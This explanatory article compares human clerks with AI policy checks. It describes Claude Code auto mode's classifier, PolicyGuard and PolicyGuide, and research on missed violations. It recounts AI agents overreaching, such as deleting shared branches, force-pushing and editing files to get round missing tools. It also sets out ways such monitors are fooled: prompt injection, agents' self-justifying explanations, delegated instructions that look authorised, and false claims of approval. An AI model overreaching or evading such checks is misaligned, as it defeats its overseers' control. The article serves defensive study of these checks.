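# AI gatekeepers and human discretion: how reliably each enforces a policy, and how AI gatekeepers are bypassed or persuaded

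## What is an AI gatekeeper, and what does it replace?

An AI gatekeeper is an AI system that decides whether an action, request or document may proceed under a written policy. The policy states what an organisation permits, to whom and on what conditions, such as which expenses a company reimburses, which purchases a shop refunds, or which files an employee may send outside the organisation. Traditionally, these decisions were made by a person consulting the policy or by ordinary software programmed with a few of its conditions. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read both the policy and the request in plain prose and decide whether to allow the request.

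Suppose a company's travel policy caps hotels at $200 a night and requires every expense to be reasonable. A storm cancels an employee's evening flight, and the only hotel near the airport with an available room charges $260. The next morning she submits the bill with a two-line explanation.

A clerk in the accounts office can pay all of this bill, pay $200 and leave her the rest, ask for proof of the cancellation, or take the matter to his manager. He has discretion, which is the authority to judge a case on its circumstances, even if that means departing from the rule.

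A fixed rule check is ordinary software that tests a stated condition and always returns the same answer for the same input. It blocks the claim because 260 is more than 200. The explanation about the storm doesn't change the result, because the program doesn't use it.

In a model-based check, a language model reads the case and the policy and gives a verdict, usually with reasons. It might block the claim because $260 exceeds the cap, or approve it because the storm made the expense reasonable. It might also escalate the case, which means passing it to a person or a stricter check. The outcome depends on the model, the instructions the company wrote for it and, to a degree, chance.

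"Guardrail" is a broader term for any technical check that limits what an AI system or its user can do, whether the check is a fixed rule or a model's judgment. If a shop lets a chatbot issue refunds, a fixed limit on the amount is a guardrail. A second model that reviews each refund against the shop's policy is both a guardrail and an AI gatekeeper.

### Rules, standards and the people who apply them

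Legal scholars would call the $200 cap a rule and the demand for reasonableness a standard. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) illustrates the difference with speed limits. A 65 mph limit is a rule because one fact settles whether a driver broke it. A law against driving faster "than is reasonable" is a standard because someone has to examine the driving conditions to decide whether a driver broke it. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) emphasizes timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard decides what it requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, and standards more work to apply.

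A fixed rule check can't apply a word like "reasonable", so a company that wants to use such a check must first turn its standards into rules. A language model can apply "reasonable" to a thousand hotel bills cheaply, so cost is now a weaker reason to turn standards into rules. The model may not apply the word well, however.

Few policies are purely rules or purely standards. Korobkin describes a spectrum between the two, and the people applying a law can move it along that spectrum without changing its wording. If courts keep excusing speeders for reasons nobody could have predicted, the 65 mph limit becomes more like a standard. If one court holds that a flat without heating is not "habitable" and later courts rely on that ruling, the standard now includes a rule. Accounts clerks also move a policy along the spectrum when they routinely waive the hotel cap for cancelled flights.

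In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the political scientist Michael Lipsky (1980) built a theory of government on this observation. He studied teachers, police officers, social workers, judges and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. He called them street-level bureaucrats and argued that their decisions, their routines and the devices they invent to cope with pressure "effectively become the public policies they carry out". For example, what a claimant receives depends on the official handling the claim as well as on the benefit levels set by the legislature.

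Lipsky did not think that more rules would end this. Welfare regulations in his day were so long, and changed so often, that staff had to choose which ones to apply. He also describes a rule that Boston's housing authority adopted in December 1968 to integrate its projects and remove employees' control over assignments. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused them would go to the bottom of the list. Many employees objected to sending people where they did not want to live, and they worried most about their traditional clients, elderly white tenants. The plan failed as employees interpreted the exceptions very generously, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and worked from some files while others went missing. They used their discretion both to help some applicants and to keep others out.

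Lipsky argued that discretion still lasts because some situations are too complicated for instructions written in advance, and because the public wants officials to respond to individual circumstances as well as to be impartial. He wrote in 1980 that society was not prepared to abandon such decisions "to machines and programmed formats".

Lipsky's point also applies to an accounts clerk in a private company, though the clerk is not a street-level bureaucrat in his sense. The clerk's habits are part of the policy that employees live under. A company that replaces the clerk with a strict check on the $200 cap may believe it has automated its existing policy, but its stranded travellers face a harsher one. If a language model replaces the clerk, something like discretion remains, but it depends on the model's training and on the instructions of whoever set it up.

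### Four properties that come apart

People who call a gatekeeper reliable may mean that it follows the rule as written, decides similar cases the same way, reaches the right outcome, or resists manipulation. A gatekeeper can do any one of these without the other three, as the hotel bill example shows.

The fixed check on the $200 cap applies the rule exactly as written, so it rejects the stranded traveller's claim, which the company would presumably want to pay. Suppose a colleague took an identical room that night, and the hotel happened to split his $260 bill over two receipts. If the check tests each receipt separately, it approves his claim and rejects hers, though the cases are alike. Anyone who notices this can evade the cap by asking for two receipts.

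A program can also be consistent without enforcing the policy. If the person who set up the software typed a hotel limit of 2,000 instead of 200, the program applies the same wrong limit to every employee. It then pays for luxury suites that the policy forbids, and anyone who notices the error can take advantage of it.

The clerk who pays the $260 has reached the right outcome, at least in this case. But he broke the cap to do it, and he might have refused the same bill on a busier afternoon. He also didn't check that there had been a storm, so an invented one would have worked as well. A coin toss would fully resist manipulation, since no story or forged receipt can affect it, but it has no other merit as a way to decide claims.

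A product that returns the same verdict a hundred times in a row is consistent, but the verdict may still be wrong, and a determined applicant might have been able to change it.

### Misses, false alarms and noise

A gatekeeper can go wrong in two directions. Its miss rate (also called the false-negative rate) is the share of real violations that it lets through. Its false-alarm rate (the false-positive rate) is the share of permitted cases that it blocks. Take an invented month with 1,000 expense claims, 50 of which break the policy:

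| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim breaks the policy | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Claim is permitted | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The check misses 10 of 50 violations, a miss rate of 20%, and blocks 38 of 950 permitted claims, a false-alarm rate of 4%. Permitted claims are so much more common than violations that those 38 make up almost half of the 78 blocked claims. Overall accuracy is even more misleading than the false-alarm rate. The check decides 95.2% of claims correctly, but a gatekeeper that approved every claim would be correct on 95% and have a miss rate of 100%.

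Both rates also depend on how a violation is defined. If any payment above the written cap is a violation, the clerk who pays the stranded traveller has missed one. But if a violation is a payment that defeats the policy's purpose, the clerk decided correctly and the fixed check raised a false alarm. A comparison of people with machines that scores decisions against the written rule will therefore count every deliberate exception as an error, even a sensible one.

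Errors can also be divided into bias and noise. An interview with McKinsey Quarterly about the book *Noise* defines bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as their unwanted variability. A company's clerks are biased towards leniency if they approve too many claims on average, and noisy if the same claim succeeds with one clerk and fails with another. In the interview, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, a co-author of the book, gives the example of judges, who ought to be interchangeable. He calls it "system noise" when they pass different sentences in an identical case. A single person can be noisy too. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes a fingerprint analyst who, given only the print, finds a match on one occasion and calls the same print inconclusive on another. If the analyst changes the answer after hearing about the ballistics evidence, the error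 is bias.

Organisations tend to discover noise by accident. The article *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a financial firm whose longtime customer mistakenly sent the same application file to two of its offices. The employees were supposed to follow the same guidelines, but their quotes were very different, and the customer took the business to a competitor.

Noise is easier to study because it can be measured without knowing the right answers. For prices, Jason Collins describes the method in a blog post on the article. The gap between two people's figures for the same case is divided by the average of the two, and this is repeated for every pair. Figures of $200 and $400 give a gap of about two thirds. For yes-or-no verdicts, noise can be measured by counting the pairs that disagree. If seven of ten clerks would pay the stranded traveller and three would refuse,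 two clerks picked at random disagree 47% of the time. One clerk in each of those pairs must be wrong, even if the company hasn't decided which.

### How a language model reaches a verdict

People have long argued for automation on the grounds that it removes noise. In the subtitle of *Governing by Algorithm* (2022), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein promised "No Noise and (Potentially) Less Bias", though he granted that algorithms can encode discrimination. The promise of no noise holds for a fixed rule check, but it may not hold for language models, which work differently.

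A language model writes its verdict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how the system then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.6 and "refuse" 0.4 on the hotel claim, and the system draws in exactly those proportions, it will refuse the stranded traveller in about four runs out of ten.

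Even at temperature zero, where the system always takes the most likely token, the same request usually doesn't get exactly the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traced this variation to the way servers process users' requests in batches. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The size of a batch affects the order of the additions, and that size depends on how busy the server is. An employee's verdict can therefore depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the same model at that moment.

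The lab, an AI company, asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". That difference is only in wording, so the count of 80 is a poor measure of how often a verdict would flip. When the lab modified the software, all 1,000 answers matched, although in a separate speed test the modified version took 42 seconds for a job that took the original 26.

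Variation should change the verdict mostly in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared runs across several models and types of chip and found that the effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. An ordinary $150 room will probably get the same answer every time, but the $260 room in a storm may not. A company also can't always choose temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, notes that some reasoning models do not accept it. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, which gives an early difference more room to grow.

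An average can hide variation between runs. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5, which has no temperature setting for users, to generate test cases for the same 43 software requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the requirements.

AI gatekeepers can also be manipulated through the text they read. Most software keeps instructions and data separate. An ordinary expense program treats the hotel amount as a number, so nothing an employee types in that field can change the cap. A language model receives the company's instructions, the policy and the employee's explanation as one continuous text, and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre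 in December 2025, technical director David C stresses that the model has no inherent boundary between these parts. In his example, which is close to a gatekeeper, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against the job requirements, and a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. Placing hidden instructions in content that an AI reads, so that it acts against its user or operator, is called prompt injection.

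Developers can mark which part of the text is data and train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but doubts they will ever prevent it completely, the way database programmers were able to prevent SQL injection. The company with the hotel policy could remove the risk by withholding the employee's explanation from the model, but the model would then have no information about the storm and could do little more with the claim than the fixed check already does.

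## How does a policy check inside a workflow work?

The gatekeeper checked the hotel claim once, after it was written, but many AI gatekeepers check work that is still in progress. The work is done by an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task by running commands and using other software. The gatekeeper must rule on each step the agent proposes before it takes effect.

A well-documented case is auto mode for Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Claude Code originally asked for permission before each of these actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests. The company worried about approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Some users turned the requests off. In auto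 mode, a second language model reviews the agent's actions in the programmer's place.

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and to all users on 10 July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several paid plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change partly with Anthropic's own experiment, in which the check blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

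### One command, from request to verdict

Anthropic keeps a log of occasions when its agents overreached. In one, a programmer asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a body of code. Programmers often keep some branches on their own machine and others on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the branches on his own machine.

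In auto mode, ordinary software first compares a command with an allowlist. The list contains tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching code, and these run without review by a model. Users can add their own entries, such as a program that formats code. Auto mode suspends entries that are too broad, such as permission to run any Python program. Many users had added these for convenience, and they would have let the most dangerous commands skip the model's review.

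Edits to files inside the project folder are also exempt. Programmers normally track changes to a project with version control, so they can inspect a bad edit later and undo it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, some files are not exempt, including the agent's own settings files.

Deleting branches on a shared server is neither harmless reading nor a project edit, so the command goes to the classifier, the language model that gives the verdict. The classifier works from a long written prompt. A fixed part of the prompt explains how to work out what a command does. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is supposed to judge the program. An organisation can customise the rest of the prompt, which covers the systems it trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions. The default list has more than twenty block rules, including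 ones against destroying data, switching off logs and sending internal data outside.

The classifier compares the command with the block rules, then with the exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. This last check applies a standard, which requires judgement, rather than a fixed rule. Anthropic instructs the classifier to apply it strictly, treating anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

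To save time and money, the classifier does this in two stages. It first answers with a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most commands pass this stage and run. If the first stage flags a command, the same model receives the same text again, but the final instruction is now to reason carefully before answering. The second stage can reuse most of the computation from the first, so it costs less than starting over.

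Anthropic lists deleting the branches among the actions that auto mode should block, because the request was vague and the damage permanent. The agent receives the denial, the reason for it, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. The agent might then delete only the branches on the programmer's machine, or ask which ones he meant.

After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the programmer has to decide. If nobody was there to ask, the March version ended the run. According to the current documentation, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working, so an unattended agent can keep making attempts, and the check must catch each one.

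### What the classifier is allowed to see

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Software first removes everything the agent wrote to explain itself and the output of its tools, such as the contents of files and web pages.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the classifier's input because they could mislead the classifier into allowing a mistake. For example, the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, or that a file was definitely its own. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because they are the main route for prompt injection. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation" and the agent obeys, the classifier doesn't receive the file. It can still block the command because the agent is about to send passwords to an outside address and the user never asked for this. The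 agent does read tool outputs, so a separate program scans them for hidden instructions and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

As a result, the classifier often can't determine where the details of a command came from. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs running on a shared system, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier receives the job's identifier but not the list of running jobs, so it can't determine whether the agent found the right job, found somebody else's or made the identifier up.

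Anthropic tried giving the classifier different inputs. It did worse on real cases of overreach when it could also read the agent's explanations and the tool outputs. With only the commands, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The company has since restored some context. The classifier now also reads the project's file of standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier, so this information doesn't depend on the agent's account.

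The classifier has little other information, so it relies heavily on the user's messages. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences for AI agents, shows this in a small demonstration in which auto mode allowed every call when the researchers put the instruction to make it in the user's own message. Up to a point this is how the system should work, since the agent is meant to follow the user's wishes. It becomes a weakness when the instruction comes from another agent. A Claude Code agent can hand part of its task to a second agent, which receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything the second agent does to carry it out looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instruction at the moment of delegation, when it can still be recognised as the first agent's, and again when the results come back.

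### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, on 52 real actions in which the agent had overreached, and on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 overreaching actions | Misses on 1,000 invented leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

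The reasoning stage receives only the commands that the filter has flagged, so it can release a command but can't block a new one. Adding this stage can therefore only reduce false alarms and increase misses. In Anthropic's test, it removed about 95% of the false alarms, but the miss rate on real overreach rose by a factor of about two and a half.

The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 9% to 30%. The same calculation for 40 false alarms in 10,000 gives 0.3% to 0.5%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses out of 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It could be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

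The interval leaves out the uncertainty from how Anthropic collected the 52 cases. They come from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on the same cases, so its 6.6% probably looks better than it would on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The classifier took the request as permission, although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording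 the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter test for approvals, in effect turning part of the standard into a rule. To clear a block, a user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. An approval normally covers one action.

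Auto mode still handles vague requests poorly. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it independently on tasks with deliberately ambiguous authorisation and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. This is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because the researchers chose difficult tasks, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. Some of the misses also occurred because auto mode exempts edits to project files from the classifier's review. These edits made up 93 of the actions in the test, or 36.8%. When an expected command-line tool was missing, agents often edited files to get the same effect.

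### How many blocks are correct?

As with the expense claims, the share of blocks that are correct depends partly on how common violations are. Anthropic doesn't say how many of its 10,000 real actions were dangerous. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 are dangerous, and that the rates measured in March apply:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 18.7 | 16.6 |
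| Dangerous actions let through | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 2% | 29% |

With both stages, auto mode blocks about 57 actions, 17 of them dangerous and 40 harmless. It lets three or four dangerous actions through, though the number could be anywhere from two to six because the 17% miss rate is uncertain.

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how many actions are assumed to be dangerous. If 5 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, 9% of blocks are correct, and if 100 are, 68% are correct. A security team that reads a log of blocked actions may therefore conclude that the check is poor when the agent just rarely attempts anything dangerous.

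In this example, the reasoning stage prevents about 808 false alarms and lets through about two more dangerous actions, or one for about every 390 false alarms prevented. That trade is worthwhile if the typical dangerous action loses an afternoon's work, but not if it deletes a customer database. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who was reviewing each action carefully.

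A wrong block also does fairly little harm. It goes to the agent, which usually finds another way after one retry, and it reaches a person only if blocks accumulate. If all 57 blocks went straight to the programmer, 40 of them would interrupt him needlessly, and he might soon start approving actions without reading them.

### PolicyGuard: checking the conversation

A programming agent mostly has to avoid doing what nobody asked for, while a customer-service agent also has to follow a procedure. An airline might allow its agent to book a flight only after the agent has identified the customer, offered insurance, listed all the details and received a clear yes. The booking command looks the same whether or not the agent took these steps.

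*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's commands against company policy before they can change a customer's account. A language model turns the policy into a checklist for each command that can make such a change. When the agent proposes one of these commands, the software holds it and sends it to a verifier, which is another language model, along with the policy, the checklist and the conversation so far. The verifier marks each item as met or not met, then passes or blocks the command. If it blocks the command, it sends the agent one to three sentences explaining what is missing, such as the customer's answer to the question about insurance. Commands that only look up information skip the verifier.

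PolicyGuard thus shows its verifier the conversation and the lookup results that Anthropic's software mostly removes. The researchers included both because they found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy they used, about two thirds, depend on something said in the conversation or found in an earlier lookup.

They also worked out what a checker loses by not seeing this history. Let p be the probability that a command complies with the policy, given the command and everything that came before it. A checker that sees only the command has to give the same score to every identical command. If the error is the squared gap between the score and the truth (1 for a command that complies, 0 for one that doesn't), the lowest average error such a checker can reach is

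E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | command)]

The first term is the error that remains even with the whole history. The second is the error added by not seeing the history, and it measures how much p varies among identical commands. Suppose half of all identical booking commands follow a clear yes and half don't. With the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero. Without it, the checker's best option is to score every command 0.5, which gives an average error of 0.25. A more capable model would do no better, because the information is missing. Auto mode has the same kind of added error when it judges the deletion of a job without seeing the list of jobs.

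An experiment supported this, using a version of the verifier that had no checklist. When the researchers also removed the conversation from the verifier's input, the agent failed in all 104 runs where it should have changed an account. When the verifier received the conversation, the agent succeeded in 26% of those runs. Anthropic's commands-only classifier had the same problem when it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

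The main test used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a set of customer-service simulations in which a language model plays the customer. An agent gets credit for a task only if all four attempts succeed and leave the database in the correct final state. The researchers also tested ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns the policy into program code, which makes it closer to a fixed rule check.

| Model used as agent and verifier | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
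|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. PolicyGuard helped all three, and almost all of the benefit came from refusals. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, and with PolicyGuard every model handled all 24 correctly in all four attempts. In the other 26, the agent has to follow the procedure and then make a change. GPT 5.4 succeeded on 5 of these and Gemini on 6, with or without PolicyGuard, while Sonnet went from 13 to 15.

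These results come from researchers testing their own system, and a gain of 12 points is only six tasks. The improvement is statistically significant when the three models are pooled, but not for every model alone. PolicyGuard helped GPT 5.4 pass only one more task out of 114 in each of the benchmark's retail and telecom sets.

Some of the benefit came from having a separate verifier. GPT 5.4 reached 58% under PolicyGuard, but only 50% when it reviewed its own proposed commands with the same policy and checklist.

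Automatic checklists can introduce errors. Kang and colleagues compared theirs with the airline's policy by hand and found that it stated 34 of the 43 requirements exactly, covered 8 in part and left one out. It also listed three free bags instead of four for certain passengers. The verifier can still consult the original policy, but it is not guaranteed to follow that policy where the checklist differs.

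A verifier that reads the conversation also sees any false claims the customer makes. The researchers told their verifier to rely on database lookups for facts, but when simulated customers falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, the number of forbidden requests that the agent handled correctly every time fell from 24 to 21. Without any check, the number was 18.

### PolicyGuide: checking the order of steps

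PolicyGuard acts only when the agent proposes a change to an account, which can be too late. A telecom agent dealing with a faulty phone has to find the cause, tell the customer what to change on the phone, and confirm that it worked. The agent can get these steps wrong without touching the account. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) calculated in *POLICYGUIDE* that 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy concern the order of steps, compared with less than 5% in the airline and retail policies.

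PolicyGuide compiles each policy into a graph in advance. Each point in the graph is a step, such as asking for identification, looking up an account, deciding whether the customer is eligible or authorising a change, and the connections show which steps may follow. After every message from the customer, a verifier starts from the last recorded position and moves forward until it reaches a step that hasn't been completed. The software passes that step to the agent as guidance before the agent replies. If a customer has made several requests, the verifier tracks each one separately. Ordinary code stores the positions, so the system doesn't rely on a model to keep track of them.

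On the same strict measure, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the results were:

| Tasks | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail (114) | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom (114) | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Average of the three | 42% | 46% | 62% |

Most of the average gain comes from telecom, where the order of steps matters most. The retail differences are too small to draw conclusions from. PolicyGuide was slightly worse than PolicyGuard at refusing forbidden airline requests, getting 22 of the 24 right in all four attempts. It still led overall on airline tasks because it completed more of the permitted changes.

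Giving the agent the graph worked much less well than combining the graph with a separate verifier. On a set of 40 telecom tasks, GPT 5.4 succeeded on 25% without help, 32.5% with the graph in its own instructions, and 35% with a separate verifier that had the policy as plain text. With both the graph and the separate verifier, it succeeded on 67.5%.

A run can end correctly even if it skipped a required step, so two of the researchers listed the steps each telecom task requires and checked the records of 160 runs against the list. With PolicyGuide, 56.2% of the runs ended correctly and followed every required step in order, compared with 17.5% with no check and 13.1% with PolicyGuard.

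The researchers also tested PolicyGuide against CRAFT, a method that simulates persuasive customers who give false reasons why they qualify for something. On 20 airline tasks, these customers got a forbidden change in 20.0% of attempts with no check, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. With four attempts at each task, that is 16, 10 and 7 successes out of 80, so the two checks differ by only three attempts. Still, the ranking fits PolicyGuide's design, which accepts a customer's word about what the customer wants and agrees to, but requires a database lookup for anything that decides eligibility.

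PolicyGuide controls the agent less tightly than its results might suggest. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message and tells the agent what to do instead, but it does not intervene again until the customer's next message. An agent that ignored the advice and immediately repeated the command would succeed. If the verifier fails, the conversation continues without it, whereas auto mode refuses any action for which the classifier returns no verdict.

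## Why do people miss violations that the rule plainly covers?

The clerk who pays the stranded traveller's $260 hotel bill may be making a deliberate exception to the cap because of the storm, or he may not have noticed the amount. Only the second case, a lapse, is plainly an error, because the clerk never made a decision about the cap.

Much of the research on lapses concerns people who look for something rare, such as a submarine on a radar screen or a weapon in a suitcase. They know what to look for and want to find it, but they still miss it for several reasons.

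### Long watches

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his laboratory test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. According to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

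*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for any organisation that responds to missed violations with a reminder to be careful.

A watcher who reports fewer targets may have become worse at distinguishing them from the background, or may just want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of targets that the watcher reports, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and F the false-alarm rate. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

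d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures sensitivity, the watcher's ability to tell targets from everything else. The second, c, is the criterion, which is higher when the watcher needs more evidence before reporting a target.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Klein and Feltmate describe two papers from that year, one supporting each view. Some early researchers thought the answer depended on pace, with sensitivity falling more when events come quickly. People may also stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of both changes. A stricter criterion can be sensible, because watchers may be learning how rare signals are, as the National Academies review suggests.

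These findings apply only loosely to someone who reviews expense claims, because Mackworth's double step was gone in a moment, while a claim stays on the screen until the clerk decides. The clerk can still miss violations for other reasons, including how rare they are.

### Rare violations

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task somewhat like screening luggage. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% of the images did, they missed 30%. In another version with both common and rare targets, people missed 11% of the common ones and 52% of the rarest. A clerk who often catches hotel bills over the cap could therefore overlook a type of violation that comes up once a year.

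Training doesn't remove the problem. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found the same effect in professional screeners (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013). According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), other researchers have found it in radiologists and in drivers watching for hazards, and it has resisted many attempts to reduce it.

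One attempt worked surprisingly well. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, but let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. The miss rates were:

| Share of images with a tool | No corrections allowed | Corrections allowed, first answers | Corrections allowed, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
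| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Many of the people who missed a rare tool had evidently noticed it, but too late to stop themselves from answering "absent". People in the group without corrections had also been working about a quarter of a second faster per image just before a miss than just before a success.

The false alarms support the same conclusion. In that group, they fell from 0.70% when half of the images contained a tool to 0.06% when 2% did. With these averages, the formulas above give a d′ of about 3.7 in both conditions, while c rises from about 0.6 to 1.4. By this rough calculation, people could still tell a tool from other objects equally well, but they became much more willing to answer "absent". The averages rest on only six or seven false alarms in each condition, so the exact values are unreliable.

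A correction key helps only if the person has seen the target. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty keypresses explain many errors in radiology, where a radiologist may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag, which is closer to the pace of the experiment. Someone approving an AI agent's commands may be faster still, and the command usually runs at once. Allowing a few seconds to withdraw an approval might catch some of these errors, but it would not help a person who never read the command.

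People may also miss rare targets because looking for them is boring and their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People who had been thinking about something else missed more targets, and in several analyses rarity made little difference once mind wandering was taken into account. This surprised the researchers, who concluded more cautiously that rarity probably also has some direct effect. Their statistical models differed by small margins, and being asked about mind wandering may itself have made people concentrate. Mind wandering also went with slower responses when there was no target, so it probably causes misses in a different way from the hasty answers that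 Fleck and Mitroff found.

### Interruptions

Interruptions seem to do harm when a person has to complete a procedure, although a telephone call helped Mackworth's watchers, whose task was monotonous and had no steps to lose track of. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, observed 98 nurses at two Sydney hospitals as they prepared and gave 4,271 doses of medicine. They recorded procedural failures, such as not checking a patient's identity, and clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose. Each interruption was associated with about 12% more procedural failures and 13% more clinical errors.

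Nurses know they must check who the patient is, so these are unintended violations of a plain rule. But the interruptions were not random. A difficult patient might cause both interruptions and mistakes, which would make the interruptions look more harmful than they are.

Permission requests also interrupt programmers, who are usually in the middle of something else. To judge a request, they have to work out what the command does and whether it fits the task, so the quickest way to get back to what they were doing is to approve it without checking.

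### Warnings that are usually wrong

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because the patient is allergic to the drug or takes another drug that interacts with it. Doctors can override these warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

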